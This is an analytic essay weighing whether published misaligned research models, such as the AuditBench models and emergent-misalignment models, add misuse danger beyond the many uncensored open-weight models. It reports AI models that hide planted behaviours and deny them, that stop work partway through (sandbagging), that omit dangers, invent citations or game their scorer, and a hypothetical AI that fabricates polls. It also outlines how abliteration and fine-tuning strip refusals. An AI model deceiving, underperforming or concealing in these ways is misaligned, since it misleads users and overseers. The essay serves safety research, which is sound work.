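# Misaligned research models and uncensored open-weight models: how much danger do the research models add?

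## Two kinds of altered model: obedient and misaligned

AI safety researchers sometimes train a language model to misbehave on purpose, so that they can test their methods of detection and repair. They may teach it to deceive, to hide a habit from its examiners or to give harmful advice. Some publish these models so that other laboratories can repeat the experiments, which means that people with bad intentions can download them too. But the same public websites already carry thousands of models with their safeguards removed, and a person who wants help with a crime can use one of those. How much danger the research models add depends on how the two kinds of model differ.

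### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine what the function computes, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, usually from a public model-sharing website such as Hugging Face, and run or alter it.

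A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after finding that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, because they keep their copies and can do what they like with them.

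The usual way to alter such a copy is fine-tuning, or continuing a model's training on a much smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. The result can be an adapter instead of a whole new model. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that turns a base model (the existing model being altered) into a different one. The common recipe replaces a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a narrow side of 64, *B* and *A* together hold about one million.

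Developers also use further training for safety. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but most of the knowledge it picked up earlier stays in place. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. One way to make it is to fine-tune the base model on examples of compliance. Another is abliteration, which finds the internal direction that carries refusal and deletes it from the weights without retraining on new examples.

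### The same two requests

An uncensored model still does what its user asks, which is a problem when the user is malicious. Researchers deliberately train a misaligned research model to show a harmful disposition so that they can study it. This training pushes the model toward behaviour its user did not ask for.

If someone types "help me break into this account" into an uncensored model, the model tries to help, and the person harmed is the account's owner. The relevant measure of its help is uplift, meaning how much a tool improves a person's ability to do a task compared with the tools they already have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the user's effective capability as a function of what the user can do unaided, what the AI can do, and what outside access they have between them. The function has no numbers in it, and it allows for help that makes no difference or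 leaves the user less capable.

A misaligned research model's response to the same request depends on how the researchers altered it. It may refuse if its base model refused and the new training didn't change that. If it answers, the answer may be good, or it may contain a flaw the researchers trained into it, so a burglar can't count on the model to deceive only other people.

If a user makes an innocent request, such as reviewing a contract, the uncensored model does it about as well as its base model would have. A misaligned model may not. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five adapters that alter Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One makes the model answer practical questions without flagging a danger that the user has mentioned. Another makes it work through roughly 25 to 60 per cent of a list and stop, sometimes with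 a remark that leaves the rest to the user. If a shopkeeper mentioned that the business might close before the year was out, the first might explain how to give notice but leave out the penalty for leaving early, while the second might review only five of the contract's twelve clauses. Both behaviours appear only when the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, suggests that oversight is low, so a shopkeeper who first tried the model out under apparent supervision would see nothing wrong.

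The first person harmed is often the user, but the range of planted behaviours is wide. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, with 14 hidden behaviours between them, for testing methods of detecting such behaviours. Some of these models invent citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, steer conversations toward emotional attachment, or pass off rigged code as a solution to an impossible problem. Others subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is a problem for more people than the user. A few just become much peppier as the conversation goes on.

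An uncensored model can also differ from its base model in more than its refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared models before and after abliteration on a betting task that had never provoked a refusal. The abliterated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in the Gemma family and 7.4 in the Qwen family. These changes are side effects, and nobody trained the models to work against the user, but a person who installs an abliterated model as an agent will get somewhat different decisions from the ones they probably expected.

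In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user directing the system to cause harm, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. This definition of misalignment fits research models badly, since their developers wanted the bad behaviour. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that "misaligned" sometimes refers to the intentions of users and sometimes to those of developers. It adds that an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none, so nobody can infer misalignment from a bad result alone. For someone who downloads a model, the user's intention is the one that matters. A model is misaligned with its user when its training gave it a disposition to leave out things like the penalty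 clause, not when it overlooks them because it is weak.

### Four combinations

Refusing harmful requests and serving the user are separate properties, so models do not fall on one line from safe through uncensored to misaligned. The best evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o that had no refusal training. They asked it 44 questions and counted answers that showed malice toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. It scored 7 per cent, because of a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. That is a serious failing, and it shows that plain compliance can hurt the user too, but the model was not generally malicious.

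The team then fine-tuned it on wrong answers to questions in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and did the same to the ordinary GPT-4o. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. When a prompt asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, the GPT-4o trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which means broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It can also occur in small open models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B went from over 95 per cent aligned answers to more than 40 per cent misaligned ones after similar training.

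| | Declines harmful requests | Carries out harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Serves its user | An ordinary chat model, straight from its developer | An uncensored model; GPT-4o without refusal training |
| Acts in ways its user did not ask for | A chat model with a hidden habit added and its refusals still intact | GPT-4o without refusal training, after fine-tuning on wrong advice |

The lower left cell has the least evidence behind it. Sheshadri and colleagues set out to plant behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with refusal training. They weren't trying to remove its refusals, so many probably survived. Some may have been lost, because fine-tuning can erode refusals even when its purpose is harmless, as Casper and colleagues note.

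The two properties are independent in the sense that every combination is possible, but one can still affect the other. When Wang and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning, in which a reasoning model receives only a score for each answer, the versions without refusal training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary ones.

The two properties can also conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current AI alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that in principle some need not. As with the two requests above, whatever makes a model review contracts more faithfully also makes it help more faithfully with harmful requests, unless something else stops it.

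### Where the term "model organism" comes from

Researchers usually call their misaligned models "model organisms of misalignment". They took the phrase from biology, where definitions vary but "model organisms" refers to species such as the fruit fly, the mouse and the roundworm, which scientists study in depth partly to learn about other species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), biologists used the term only occasionally before the 1990s. It spread with the genome-sequencing projects of that decade, and the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list of model organisms in 2000.

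The use of model organisms in AI dates from 2023, when a group at Anthropic published *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which proposed building small demonstrations of the failures that people feared from advanced AI. The group argued that without them, nobody could tell when deception would arise or which remedies would work. The analogy to naturally occurring organisms such as fruit flies is loose, because researchers give these models their defects. The models are closer to mice that a laboratory breeds to develop a disease.

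The proposal described a scale of realism. At the bottom, researchers explicitly train a model to do the bad thing, which shows only that it can. Further up, the behaviour appears in a setting that favours it, then under normal training, and at the top it appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. Models from very different points on this scale are now all called model organisms. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as language models "trained to exhibit undesired or unnatural behaviours", which covers both an eight-billion-parameter model that stops work early and a version of GPT-4o that recommends bank robbery.

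Misaligned research models vary partly because researchers build them for different purposes. In *three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward distinguishes models that make a problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety technique, models that show how realistic training can go wrong, and models in which researchers try to create the thing they fear. He puts AuditBench in the first group and emergent misalignment in the second. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues, from evaluations that included AuditBench, that existing model organisms behave unnaturally and that the field should build more natural ones.

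The 2023 proposal also considered whether such models might themselves do harm. The researchers thought that current ones could not, because they would only fine-tune existing models and expected no large gain in capability from that. The remaining danger was a model capable enough to influence its makers or break out of its datacenter. That assessment depended on nobody releasing the models publicly, but Sheshadri and colleagues released all of theirs, along with the training data and the pipeline that made them.

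### Habits and aims

People often say that a misaligned model has "goals of its own", which can mean at least two things. It can mean that the model has a trained habit, a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain sort of input. The stronger meaning is that the model has a pursued aim, so it picks actions because they bring some outcome nearer and looks for another route when one is blocked.

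Shah and colleagues make a related distinction between short-horizon and long-horizon goals. One of their short-horizon cases is sycophancy, in which a model rates an argument more highly when the user claims to like it. Their long-horizon cases are hypothetical. In one, an AI system helping to plan a city decides to give every neighbourhood the same layout. It persuades the planners, fabricates polls in favour of the plan and hides complaints. Sycophancy needs no plan, whereas the fake polls make sense only as a step toward getting the layout built. Shah and colleagues count both as misalignment, because they define "knowingly" broadly enough to cover biases that the model could not put into words. Calling a model misaligned therefore leaves open whether it is working toward anything.

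For the published research models described above, habit is a better-supported description than aim. The models in AuditBench learned concealment from examples, even though it looks much like an aim. After the first round of training, they often confessed to their hidden behaviour when asked. So the team ran an automated interrogation of a model in the same role, kept the conversations that ended in a confession, and had another language model rewrite the answers so that they gave nothing away. The team then trained a second adapter on the rewritten conversations and added it to the first. The finished model denies its hidden behaviour because its training examples contained denials, so it need not have any plan to protect a secret. It is also playing a role, since the training teaches it to be a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and the team's tests began by telling it that this was its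 name.

Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. A model altered to give bad car advice also becomes misaligned on other subjects. Wang and colleagues traced this spread to internal features that correspond to characters, above all a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature made an unaltered GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the altered versions. A character affects answers on every subject, but it is not a goal that the model works toward from one step to the next.

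Some researchers do try to build models with bad goals of their own. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* suggested telling a model in its prompt to pursue a bad goal, such as informing users that the AI hates them, while rewarding it for helpful answers in conversations with a training label. The test is whether the model pursues the bad goal once the label changes. Even if it does, the goal came from the prompt, so the paper also raised the question of whether the behaviour would survive after further training had moved the instruction into the weights.

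Sheshadri and colleagues scored their models by counting how often a behaviour appears, but this can't show whether a model has a strong habit or a steady aim, since both produce high counts. A better test would block the model's usual route to the result and see whether it tries another. The shopkeeper with the unread penalty clause loses the same money whether the model has a habit or an aim. The difference begins to matter when a model works for hours with tools and access to other systems. A habit would then spoil the work, while a model with an aim could use the tools for something that neither the user nor the researchers chose.

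## What a malicious user can already download

Malicious users can already download a large and growing number of uncensored models for free, often small enough to run on a home computer. A misaligned research model gives them something new only if they can't get it from those models. Researchers have published three large studies of uncensored models since 2025. Their estimates of how many exist differ, and their estimates of how often people build criminal tools with them differ more sharply.

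### How refusals come out

Whoever removes a model's refusals does not have to teach it anything about crime, because refusal training left most of that knowledge in place.

Abliteration is based on the finding that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its internal activity, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with that many dimensions. If a request pushes the model's activity far enough along the refusal direction in this space, the model declines. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) explains that abliteration prevents the model from representing that direction at all. In principle, whatever the model represents at right angles to it survives, but the separation is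 imperfect, as the changed bets of the abliterated Gemma and Qwen models showed.

Retraining is older and usually costs more. Some people train the model on harmful material, which makes it more willing to produce similar material. Others take ordinary conversations, delete every refusal and moral caveat, and train on the rest. The model then learns to answer without hedging, even if the examples contain nothing harmful. Both methods leave the base model's knowledge largely intact, though harmful examples may add to it. Retraining is still cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used an adapter to remove most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

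Merging combines the weights of several models into one. It cannot remove refusals unless one of the models already lacks them, so a hobbyist might merge an uncensored model with one that is better at reasoning, hoping to get both qualities. The result is usually a compromise. In one case that Lin and colleagues examined, merging a model that answered 85 per cent of harmful prompts with one that answered 47 per cent produced a model that answered 58 per cent. An exception was the most compliant model in Sokhansanj's tests, a merge that refused less often than one of the models it was made from.

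Most of the files on public hubs have also gone through compression, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each and about four gigabytes at four bits. Compression removes no refusals, and it does not bring them back either. Lin and colleagues picked 12 models of each kind at random and put 55 harmful prompts to them and to the models they came from:

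| How someone made the model | Harmful prompts that the parent models answered | Harmful prompts that the new models answered |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

The team counted a prompt as answered if the reply contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so a rambling or useless reply would count. They therefore also had two language models grade the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged above 4, while the ordinary ones stayed below 2. None of the methods worked completely. With only 12 models in each group, the gap between retraining and abliteration may be due to chance.

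Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little success. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper said that the best protections a developer can add after the main training usually withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at most. He was more hopeful about filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In one project on biological hazards, this made a model about ten times as resistant as earlier methods had. Filtering works because the model never learns the dangerous material, so removing its refusals doesn't expose it. It can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

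General ability seems to survive removal fairly well, according to research that Sokhansanj cites, though he put only unsafe prompts to his own sample.

### How many there are

The most recent of the three studies comes from the AI security firm 10a Labs. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. They found 17,727 candidates, which they sorted using GPT-5, and it discarded about 30 per cent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Nobody checked the sorting against human judgement, so the figures could be too high or too low.

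Sokhansanj also used a keyword search, with a cutoff of 9 September 2025, and kept 8,608 repositories (pages on a hub that each hold a published model). His keywords included "roleplay", which also matches models that people built for writing fiction without removing any safeguards.

Lin and colleagues wanted to catch uncensored models whose descriptions do not mention censorship. They collected 17,104 candidates and built a network linking each model to the models and datasets it came from. They labelled about 2,400 of the models as censored or uncensored by reading their descriptions, then trained a classifier to label the rest from each model's own description and those of its neighbours. For example, if a model with an uninformative page descends from an uncensored one and trained on a toxic dataset, the classifier will probably call it uncensored. The classifier identified 11,598 uncensored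 models. It agreed with the team's labels about 99 per cent of the time, but those labels rested on what uploaders had written. As a firmer check, the team ran 84 of the supposedly uncensored models and judged all of them uncensored.

The total of 11,598 models is high partly because it includes any model without proper safeguards, even those that nobody trained to refuse. The most popular entry is an ordinary model from the French company Mistral with nearly 20 million downloads. A malicious user can use a model like that without altering it, so it belongs in the supply, but hobbyists did not remove safeguards from all 11,598 models. About three-quarters of the entries are compressed copies.

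WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026. Another news report, Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), gave a count of more than 6,500 for July, based on tags that advertise missing safeguards.

| Who counted | Date | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
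| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including copies and models that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match a list of keywords, including copies | 8,608 |
| Casper | Late 2025 | Results of searching the hub for two words | About 7,000 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
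| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with tags that advertise missing safeguards | Over 6,500 |

The supply of uncensored models has grown, judging by counts that one team made in one way. The last column might suggest a decline when read from top to bottom, but it can't show a trend because its figures come from different teams and methods. WXXI News reported about 600 abliterated models in 2024, a tenth of the number in May 2026. Lin and colleagues found 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj found that growth slowed in the summer of 2025 and thought the cause was a shortage of notable new open models to alter.

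In November 2025 somebody released a program that automates abliteration, which had previously required a working knowledge of a model's internals. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The program accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. Without those models, the figure is about 155 a month, still well above the earlier average, so automation probably explains much of the rise but not all.

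Someone who wants help with a crime needs only one model that answers, so the three-thousandth uncensored model adds little danger unless it comes from a stronger base model. The speed with which people alter new releases matters more. Sokhansanj saw jumps in the number of new uncensored models that seemed to follow the major open releases, and one uploader in the 10a Labs data altered models from 72 families in 79 days. A malicious user can therefore expect an uncensored version of most popular open models soon after they appear, whichever company made them. Chinese models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen family, were the base for 1 per cent of new uncensored models in early 2024 and for roughly half since the spring of 2025.

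Few individuals own the hardware needed to run the largest open models. Models of three to eight billion parameters make up 41 per cent of the models 10a Labs found, because they run on ordinary laptops and gaming computers.

### How readily they answer

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. GPT-5 judged each reply. Sokhansanj also marked 300 of the replies himself, and disagreed with GPT-5 about whether the model had complied in only one. The altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent. (10a Labs quotes 74.1 per cent for the altered models, from an earlier version of the paper.) Size made no consistent difference, and an altered model with 14 billion parameters came sixth, ahead of many larger ones.

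The language model DeepSeek R1 drafted these requests and Sokhansanj revised them. Not all of them would interest a criminal. Many test compliance with Chinese and European rules. One asks for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and a model that writes it counts as complying with an unsafe request. Sokhansanj's category of harmful instructions, which includes a phishing script aimed at elderly people, is closer to what a malicious user would want. The unaltered models almost never complied with these instructions and the altered ones complied more than 75 per cent of the time, though the category has only a handful of prompts.

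Lin and colleagues also broke their results down by subject. Their uncensored models answered 89 per cent of requests about malware, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary models, but only 40 per cent of requests for adult content. The low figure for adult content is odd, given how many people alter models for erotic role-play. The test may be partly responsible, since it would count a model that writes a scene and adds a standard disclaimer as refusing.

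These percentages measure willingness, and a willing model can still write malware that does not run.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs that use or recommend uncensored models. It found 1,643, more than a third of which were general chatbots. GPT-5 classed 411 of the 1,643 (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve good or bad purposes, and apparently classed none as harmless.

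Lin and colleagues did the same kind of search less than a year earlier, with very different results. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 repositories by hand and found 229 programs that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these, about 6 per cent, to be malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling, not hacking, and one of them imitates Hitler.

The later date may explain part of the gap, because people were starting many more such projects by late 2025. 10a Labs also included programs that merely recommend an uncensored model. But the largest difference is probably in the judging. The 25 per cent comes from a single model's unchecked classifications, and its prompt evidently left a lot of room to label programs suspicious, while the two professionals may have read innocent intentions into vague descriptions. Neither figure measures crime, since a fraudster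 has little reason to publish the code. Most of the published programs also attract little notice. The 1,643 programs have about 11,600 stars (the site's equivalent of likes) between them, or roughly seven each.

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums, where 32 of 16,106 listings mentioned uncensored models. Most of these advertised a product, and in the others experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale. The team also identified 52 commercial websites that ran on uncensored models, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users, and journalists had reported that it hosted prompts involving the sexual abuse of children. The service had renamed two freely available uncensored models, so its customers could not tell where they came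 from. Harm of this kind is already happening and does not require a model with great technical ability.

The 10a Labs sample contains 257 cybersecurity tools, some of them presumably for defenders, and nine programs built solely to generate malware. 10a Labs describes the malware generators as conventional programs on top of other people's models. Their builders wanted a model that follows instructions, and they added the malicious purpose themselves through prompts, interfaces and connections to other software, without altering the model any further.

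### Why takedowns do little

Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that uploading uncensored models violates Hugging Face's content policy, but that the hub did not look for such models and acted only when a user reported one. About 17 per cent of the models they found were labelled as not for all audiences, which warns visitors but leaves the file available. Stokel-Walker reported that by November 2026, after Nvidia had bought the hub, Hugging Face had removed one model that its makers marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

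Stricter enforcement would be difficult because of how the files spread. Suppose someone abliterates a popular model and uploads it. Soon another user, who may never have been in contact with the first, compresses it into several formats and publishes them under a separate account. A registry that installs models with a single command may then list one of these versions, and programs start to use it by default. If the hub deletes the original, all the later copies still work, including those on people's own computers. 10a Labs found that only 24 per cent of uploaders of originals also make copies. Others had made about 1,800 copies of one uploader's 192 models.

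Copies also spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues searched five other model-sharing sites for the models they had identified there, and found a third of them on at least one site. Two of the five sites promised improvements after the team notified them. None of this copying depends on what is wrong with a model, so a misaligned research model could spread in the same way.

Copying is much more concentrated than uploading. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs data, and Sokhansanj found that five accounts served 61 per cent of all downloads. A hub would remove far more by acting against a few large copiers than by acting against a thousand uploaders. It would also remove a lot of innocent material, because one of the three largest copiers has published more than 26,000 models, most of which have nothing to do with removing refusals.

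An account that had made 11 per cent of the copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The team cites this as evidence that removal does not work, saying that the account's 936 files still exist as further copies elsewhere. But they don't say how many of the 936 they could still find, which weakens their case. Removing a big copier may still inconvenience people who rely on that account, at least until somebody else takes over.

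Even if a hub deleted every uncensored model, anyone could still download the original open-weight models and uncensor them again. WXXI News reported that the automated method for doing this can take as little as a few minutes.

Some users no longer need to download an uncensored model. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on a large service that resells access to language models, but some companies sell access directly. According to 10a Labs, one of these companies commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist, and other people have republished that model 73 times. The company's price list includes an uncensored model at 20 cents per million tokens of input, or roughly 750,000 words. According to SC Media, which cites a TechCrunch report, a start-up offers uncensored versions of open models such as the Chinese GLM-5.3 through a web browser. Its co-founder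 argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do, and some security firms find such models useful for testing their own systems. The start-up had no robust identity checks at the time of the report.

Services like these let customers use models too large for their own computers. They are also easier to police than downloaded models. The operator can refuse a customer, keep records or shut down, whereas a person with a copy on a laptop can go on using it unobserved.

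## The view that misaligned research models add nothing to this supply

If anyone can download a capable model that almost never refuses, publishing a misaligned one may make no difference to people with bad intentions. Two arguments support this view. The argument from weakness is that research models can't do serious harm. The argument from availability is that, whatever a research model can do, a malicious user already has access to a model that does it at least as well.

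### The argument from weakness

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic judged in their 2023 proposal, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, that their models would be too weak to do serious harm, partly because they planned only to fine-tune existing ones. They also noted that the best models of the time still failed a test of autonomous replication, the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

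The group also thought that researchers should do this work early. If a kind of failure appears only in models above a certain level of ability, the safest model to study is the weakest one that shows it. Researchers who wait will run the same experiments on models that can do more damage. In 2023, models could already explain what deception was and why it might be useful, but they couldn't yet cause a catastrophe, so the group considered it an unusually good time to start.

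Later work suggests that weak models often suffice. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned nine models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and all of them became misaligned well beyond the subject of their training. Even a Llama model with one billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9 per cent of the time, and a model that small would be little help to someone trying to cause harm. But larger models tended slightly to be both more misaligned and more coherent, which gives researchers a reason to prefer them. Sheshadri and colleagues used a base model with 70 billion parameters for the main AuditBench experiments, and they wanted results that would carry over to more capable models, an aim that conflicts with the advice to use the weakest model.

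Hubinger's group offered its reassurance only "so long as model organisms of misalignment are not released publicly", and researchers have since released many of them. This doesn't show that the released models are dangerous. The group described only the risk inside a laboratory, and a model that can't copy itself in Anthropic's datacenter probably can't do so on a personal laptop either.

But releasing a model does change who can do harm with it. Hubinger's group was worried about what a model might do on its own, and a test of autonomous replication is a reasonable check for that. The test is much less informative about what a person could do with the model's help. A model can write a convincing threat to an elderly widow without being able to escape from a datacenter. The role-play service that hosted prompts about the sexual abuse of children ran on ordinary downloadable models, which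 didn't need to be capable of causing a catastrophe. The group was not writing about harms of this size, so its argument doesn't rule them out. It also recommended revisiting its answers once the research had made some progress.

Developers can't recall or reliably fix a published model, so according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) they have to set the margin of safety differently for open-weight models. Anyone who releases a research model because it is weak is therefore relying on it to stay harmless for as long as copies exist. The weights will probably stay harmless because they don't improve, but the tools that people connect to them might.

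This view is less likely to be right about the training data and the code, because people can reuse them on other base models, including newer ones. Hubinger's group hoped to have its experiments ready so that it could push a "re-run" button whenever a new generation of models arrived. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their pipeline, so other people can also run it on new models.

### The argument from availability

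The view is stronger if it doesn't depend on research models being weak. The argument from availability doesn't, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A malicious user wants a model that is capable and does what they ask.
2. Uncensored models meet both requirements, and anyone can download them for free.
3. A misaligned research model is no more capable than its base model, and it does what its user asks less reliably than an uncensored model does.
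4. So whatever a malicious user could do with the research model, they could do at least as well without it.
5. So publishing the research model does not increase the harm that malicious users can do.

The conclusion is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to the risk that exists without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, reports a broad consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way, with closed models and other technologies among the alternatives. Suppose the best existing tool helps a user with some task to degree *b*, and the research model would help to degree *m*. A user who can choose between them gains *m* − *b* if *m* is greater than *b*, and otherwise gains nothing, however large *m* is.

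The second premise has the most evidence behind it. Hobbyists publish uncensored versions of most popular open models soon after they appear, so *b* goes up with every strong release. Research models tend to lag behind these releases. Sheshadri and colleagues built theirs on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, whereas people can already use an uncensored version of the much newer GLM-5.3.

The third premise makes one claim about capability and another about obedience. The most telling result on capability comes from one of the smallest changes Turner and colleagues made. They altered a single layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a rank-1 adapter, and up to 21.5 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions became misaligned. The adapter contains only thousands of numbers, which leaves little room for new knowledge about weapons or hacking. It seems to have changed what the model does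 with the knowledge it already had.

The claim about obedience is less certain. A model that invents citations or stops a third of the way through a list would frustrate a fraudster as much as anyone else, and it may still refuse to help with the fraud. A commenter on Turner and colleagues' post predicted that no amount of general "evilness" would overcome a model's refusals unless its training included examples of answering harmful requests. The commenter reasoned that the training examples pair innocent questions with bad answers, so they don't teach the model to accept bad questions. This was only a prediction, though, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

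The step to the fourth line requires a research model to be no better than the alternatives at any harmful task. Being worse on average isn't enough, because people can keep several models and use each for what it does best. For example, AuditBench includes models trained to steer conversations toward emotional attachment, which might be useful to someone running a romance scam. An uncensored model with a good prompt may work just as well, but someone would have to test that.

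OpenAI has used the same kind of reasoning to defend an ordinary open model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the company's biology tests, some existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance what people could do in biology with open weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which reports how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, is slightly less reassuring. It allows that the release may add some new biological capability, although the fine-tuned model remained below OpenAI's o3 on average.

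When people have worked this argument out with measurements, they have found that the added danger is small but not zero. Misaligned research models should add less than gpt-oss did, because their makers start from models that are already public and add bad habits without trying to add skill. But unless its third premise holds without exceptions, the argument from availability doesn't show that they add nothing.

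Withholding the models would also achieve little, since they take little time and hardware to train. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports training each of its adapters in 80 to 150 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. A malicious person who preferred a misaligned model to an obedient one could therefore make their own in a few hours.

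### What researchers published, and why

Most researchers who publish these models justify it by saying it helps other researchers. Turner and colleagues released all their code, datasets and fine-tuned models in 2025 to speed up work on emergent misalignment. Earlier open models were hard to study because even the most misaligned of them, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time and incoherent ones about a third of the time. The new models gave misaligned answers up to about 40 per cent of the time, and nearly all their answers were coherent.

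A reader commenting on their post raised a risk that didn't involve criminals. The training data was online as plain text, and the reader worried that an automated scraper might collect it for training a future model. The team agreed that harm was unlikely but that the fix was easy, and compressed the files. The repository later held an encrypted version with the password in the setup instructions, which may stop a scraper but won't stop a person who reads them.

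Sheshadri and colleagues gave a similar reason for releasing AuditBench. Researchers were building automated investigators to find hidden behaviours in models, but had no common set of models to test them on. Earlier work had produced only a handful of models with hidden behaviours, and human investigators can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had already released one such model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, also hoping that it would serve as a testbed. That model exploits flaws in the system that scores its answers and conceals that it is doing so.

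Published research models do help safety research. Researchers tested limited-parameter finetuning, a method that looks for hidden behaviours by retraining a small fraction of a model, on seven AuditBench models as well as their own. The AuditBench models were a better test because somebody else had chosen and hidden the behaviours. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues more generally that open weights help safety research outside AI companies, because outsiders can fine-tune the models, examine their internal activity and use versions that don't refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues generated some of their training data with a version of Claude that Anthropic had made to be helpful without the usual refusals, which most outside researchers can't get. If nobody published research models, few people outside AI companies could do this work.

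Other teams have kept their models private. Papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, include a checklist with a question about safeguards for releasing anything with a high risk of misuse. The limited-parameter finetuning team answered that the question did not apply because any of its models with a high risk for misuse "have not been and will not be publicly ..." and its datasets were too narrow to pose such a risk. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave the same answer because the researchers had used their fine-tuned models for evaluation and had not released them.

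The limited-parameter finetuning statement is hard to interpret because it doesn't identify which of the team's models, if any, carry a high risk. The team also supplied the code and data needed to reproduce its results, so anyone with those files and a couple of hours on a suitable machine can recreate the withheld adapters. Emergent misalignment shows that finetuning on narrow data can make a model misbehave broadly. The team did train its models to behave well outside the trigger conditions, which probably helps, but the statement relies on the narrowness of the data instead.

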